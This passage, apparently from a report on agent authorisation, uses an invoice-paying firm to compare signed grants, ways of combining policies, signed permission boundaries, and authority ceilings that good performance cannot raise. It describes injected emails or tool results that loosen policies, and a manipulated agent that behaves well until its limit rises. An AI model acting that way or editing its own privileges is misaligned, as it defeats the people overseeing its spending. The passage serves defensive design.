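Signed grants also don't yet work well across organisations, where they would be most useful. *AIP* (2026) rates Biscuit highly but explains that it is a token format, not an identity system, so two organisations that adopt it separately have no standard way to accept each other's grants. *AIP* proposes its own protocol to fill the gap. UCAN, another format, has a similar purpose but nests each grant inside the next, so the token grows with the square of the chain's length.

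The invoice firm doesn't need any of this. All its payments go through one function, so it can keep its grants in a database that the agents cannot edit. Signatures would be more useful if the firm's agent negotiated prices with a supplier's agent, because the supplier could verify the authority of the firm's agent without access to the firm's database.

### Who writes the policy

Suppose a supplier asks for a $1,500 deposit before the firm has opened an order. The request is genuine, but nobody thought of deposits when they wrote the policy, so line 7 blocks the payment. The firm could ask four different authors to fix this.

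The agent's developers know exactly how the tools work. They would know, for instance, that the payment function takes an amount with no currency, so a limit of "2,000 or less" also permits a payment of £2,000, which is worth more than $2,000. However, they may not know how the firm handles deposits, and if the firm bought the agent, it might have to wait for the next release.

An administrator can change the rule the same day and knows the firm's procedures, but could easily miss the currency problem. Someone under pressure to pay one supplier may also write a rule that allows deposits to every supplier.

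The clerk who uses the agent knows most about this deposit and can phone the supplier, so the clerk can judge a single exception well but may not write good standing rules. In Yan's study, people who wrote their own rules stopped fewer than half of the actions they had not requested.

A language model could draft a deposit rule in seconds, but the request came in a supplier's email, and an attacker could send the same email. Progent partly addresses this by having the model decide, before it receives the tool's result, whether a policy needs an update. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's result may still cause an update to loosen the limits. The solver can detect that the limits have loosened, but a person or a fixed rule must then refuse the change.

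Models also leave gaps in the rules they write. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, an older model, write AgentSpec rules for simulated household robots. About 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. In tests with self-driving cars, o1's rules kept the cars from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios, while the researchers' own rules did so in all eight.

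The clerk should probably approve this one deposit payment while an administrator and a developer write a permanent rule together. A model can help draft the rule, as long as someone reviews it before it takes effect.

Firms also need a way to combine rules set by different parties. Zou and colleagues take the intersection, so the agent can take an action only if the developer and the operator both permit it and it fits the current context. If the developer allows payments of up to $50,000, the operator allows up to $2,000 and the current invoice is for $1,450, the agent can pay at most $1,450.

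Progent instead applies the organisation's fixed policy first and consults the task's policy only when no fixed rule matches. Shi and colleagues state that the combination can never allow more than the fixed policy, but under their algorithm this holds only for actions the fixed policy explicitly forbids. In their AgentDojo tests, the fixed policy allowed only read-only tools, yet the agent could still take other actions under the task policies. An organisation that uses this method should therefore write its hard limits as "forbid" rules. The task's policy also can't narrow anything the organisation has explicitly allowed.

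### When the policy itself is wrong

Zou and colleagues object that policy engines such as OPA and Cedar "fail open" when misconfigured. If an administrator types $20,000 instead of $2,000, the engine enforces the $20,000 limit. The system cannot detect the mistake because only the policy defines what the agent may do.

AgentKernel addresses this with a series of signed boundaries. The developer signs the widest permissions the agent can ever have, the operator signs a smaller set, and each later stage can only remove permissions. If the developer had signed a maximum of $5,000, the administrator's mistake would have raised the payment limit only to $5,000.

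One reply is that somebody has to write the outer boundary too. A developer who sells the same agent to many firms has a reason to set a high maximum, and a signed maximum of $50,000 would not prevent the $20,000 mistake. Signed boundaries help only when an earlier author was stricter than a later one.

Another reply is that many mistakes fail closed. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so if an administrator forgets a rule, the agent can't do something it should and somebody reports the problem. Rules that allow too much are the dangerous mistakes, because they tend to go unreported.

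Firms can also check for such mistakes before an edited policy takes effect. A solver like Progent's could compare the new policy with the old one and report that the new one allows payments between $2,000 and $6,000 that the old one would have held for a clerk. (The weekly total in line 4 still rules out automatic payments above $6,000.) The comparison wouldn't catch an error in the first version, so the firm should also test the policy with a few requests it ought to refuse, such as a payment of $2,001 without a clerk's approval.

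The objection is a good reason to add a second, independent limit, but policy languages are still useful. AgentKernel uses policies to restrict actions within the signed boundary. It also depends on a central registry, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge identities at will. They leave formal proofs of their guarantees to later work. For a small firm, a spending limit set at the bank would provide much of the same protection at less cost.

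### Earned authority under a fixed ceiling

Firms often want to give a new agent little authority and extend it as the agent proves reliable. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend this kind of "graduated autonomy", with continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or reduce access. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) accepts the idea but proposes a ceiling on the agent's authority that good performance cannot raise.

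The person who issues the grant sets the ceiling, B, and some smaller initial authority. Later, the system can propose a different level of authority, and a monitor outside the agent's control applies this formula:

authority now = proposed authority ∩ B

Lowering the agent's limit requires no justification, but raising it requires whatever evidence the grant specifies. Only a new grant from the person can change the ceiling, B. For example, the invoice agent might start with a limit of $500 and a ceiling of $2,000. Its limit could rise to $2,000 after 1,000 correct payments and would stay there even after 100,000.

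The argument for the ceiling is that an agent can be competent without being resistant to attack. One that has handled 1,000 genuine invoices correctly may still obey the first malicious one. If the agent's record in its own sessions can raise its limit, a manipulated agent could also behave well until that happened. The firm should therefore plan for $2,000 thefts from the first day, even while the limit is $500. The lower limit protects the firm better only if raising it requires something the agent can't produce, such as an independent audit or a new signature from the manager.

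Under this proposal, a manager can still raise the limit of an agent that does well, as firms do for employees, by signing a new grant with a higher ceiling. The ceiling only prevents automatic increases.

Zhang and Zhang add a second condition, a list of changes that leave the grant in force. The provider might replace the model, a developer might add a tool, or the agent might move from preparing payments to sending them. Any unlisted change suspends the grant, even if the next payment is for $5. This addresses a risk that ordinary policies don't cover, because their rules can stay the same while the model changes.

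Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often the second condition would interrupt an agent over harmless changes. If the provider updated its model every week and the grant did not permit updates, the manager would have to renew the grant 52 times a year and would probably stop reading it.

### Standards for agent identity and delegation

Official standards are at an early stage. Zhang and Zhang cite NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced on 17 February 2026, and a project on software and AI agent identity and authorisation at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. OWASP announced its Agent Control Standard only in September 2026, so few firms can have much experience with it.

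A firm that chooses a specialised language now may have to rewrite its policies when a standard emerges. This is less of a problem if the firm keeps a plain record of each grant, because it can translate the record into another format later.

### What to require now

Delegation languages belong in the advanced tier for now. Progent performs well on benchmarks, but those benchmarks do not test delegation between agents with different powers. Several of the signed-grant systems appeared only in 2026, and organisations that want to exchange grants lack a common format. The invoice firm could write the eleven lines above in ordinary code.

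The best argument for requiring a policy language sooner is that rules scattered through several programs are hard for a manager to read or an auditor to check. Policies in a single language are easier to review, and software can flag any edit that widens access. The benefit is small for a firm with two agents, but a firm with dozens of agents and several teams writing rules has good reason to adopt a language now. A general language it already uses would be a sensible place to start.

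Expiry dates, a ban on self-granted privileges and a record of every grant don't require a specialized policy language. The joint guidance combines all three in one recommendation against agents modifying their own privileges or "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded ...". Taken literally, the second part might permit unapproved delegation as long as it expires and is recorded. The requirement should instead be that a person or a fixed rule outside the model approves every delegation, and that every grant has an expiry time and a record.

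All three are easy to build and test. A tester can present an expired grant, tell the agent to raise its own limit, and try to trace a randomly chosen payment back to a person. The ban on self-granted privileges should apply to every agent, since an agent that can edit its own limits effectively has none. Expiry and records should be mandatory wherever one agent passes authority to another. Expiry times can vary with the task, from ten minutes for the attachment reader to 90 days for the invoice agent's main grant.
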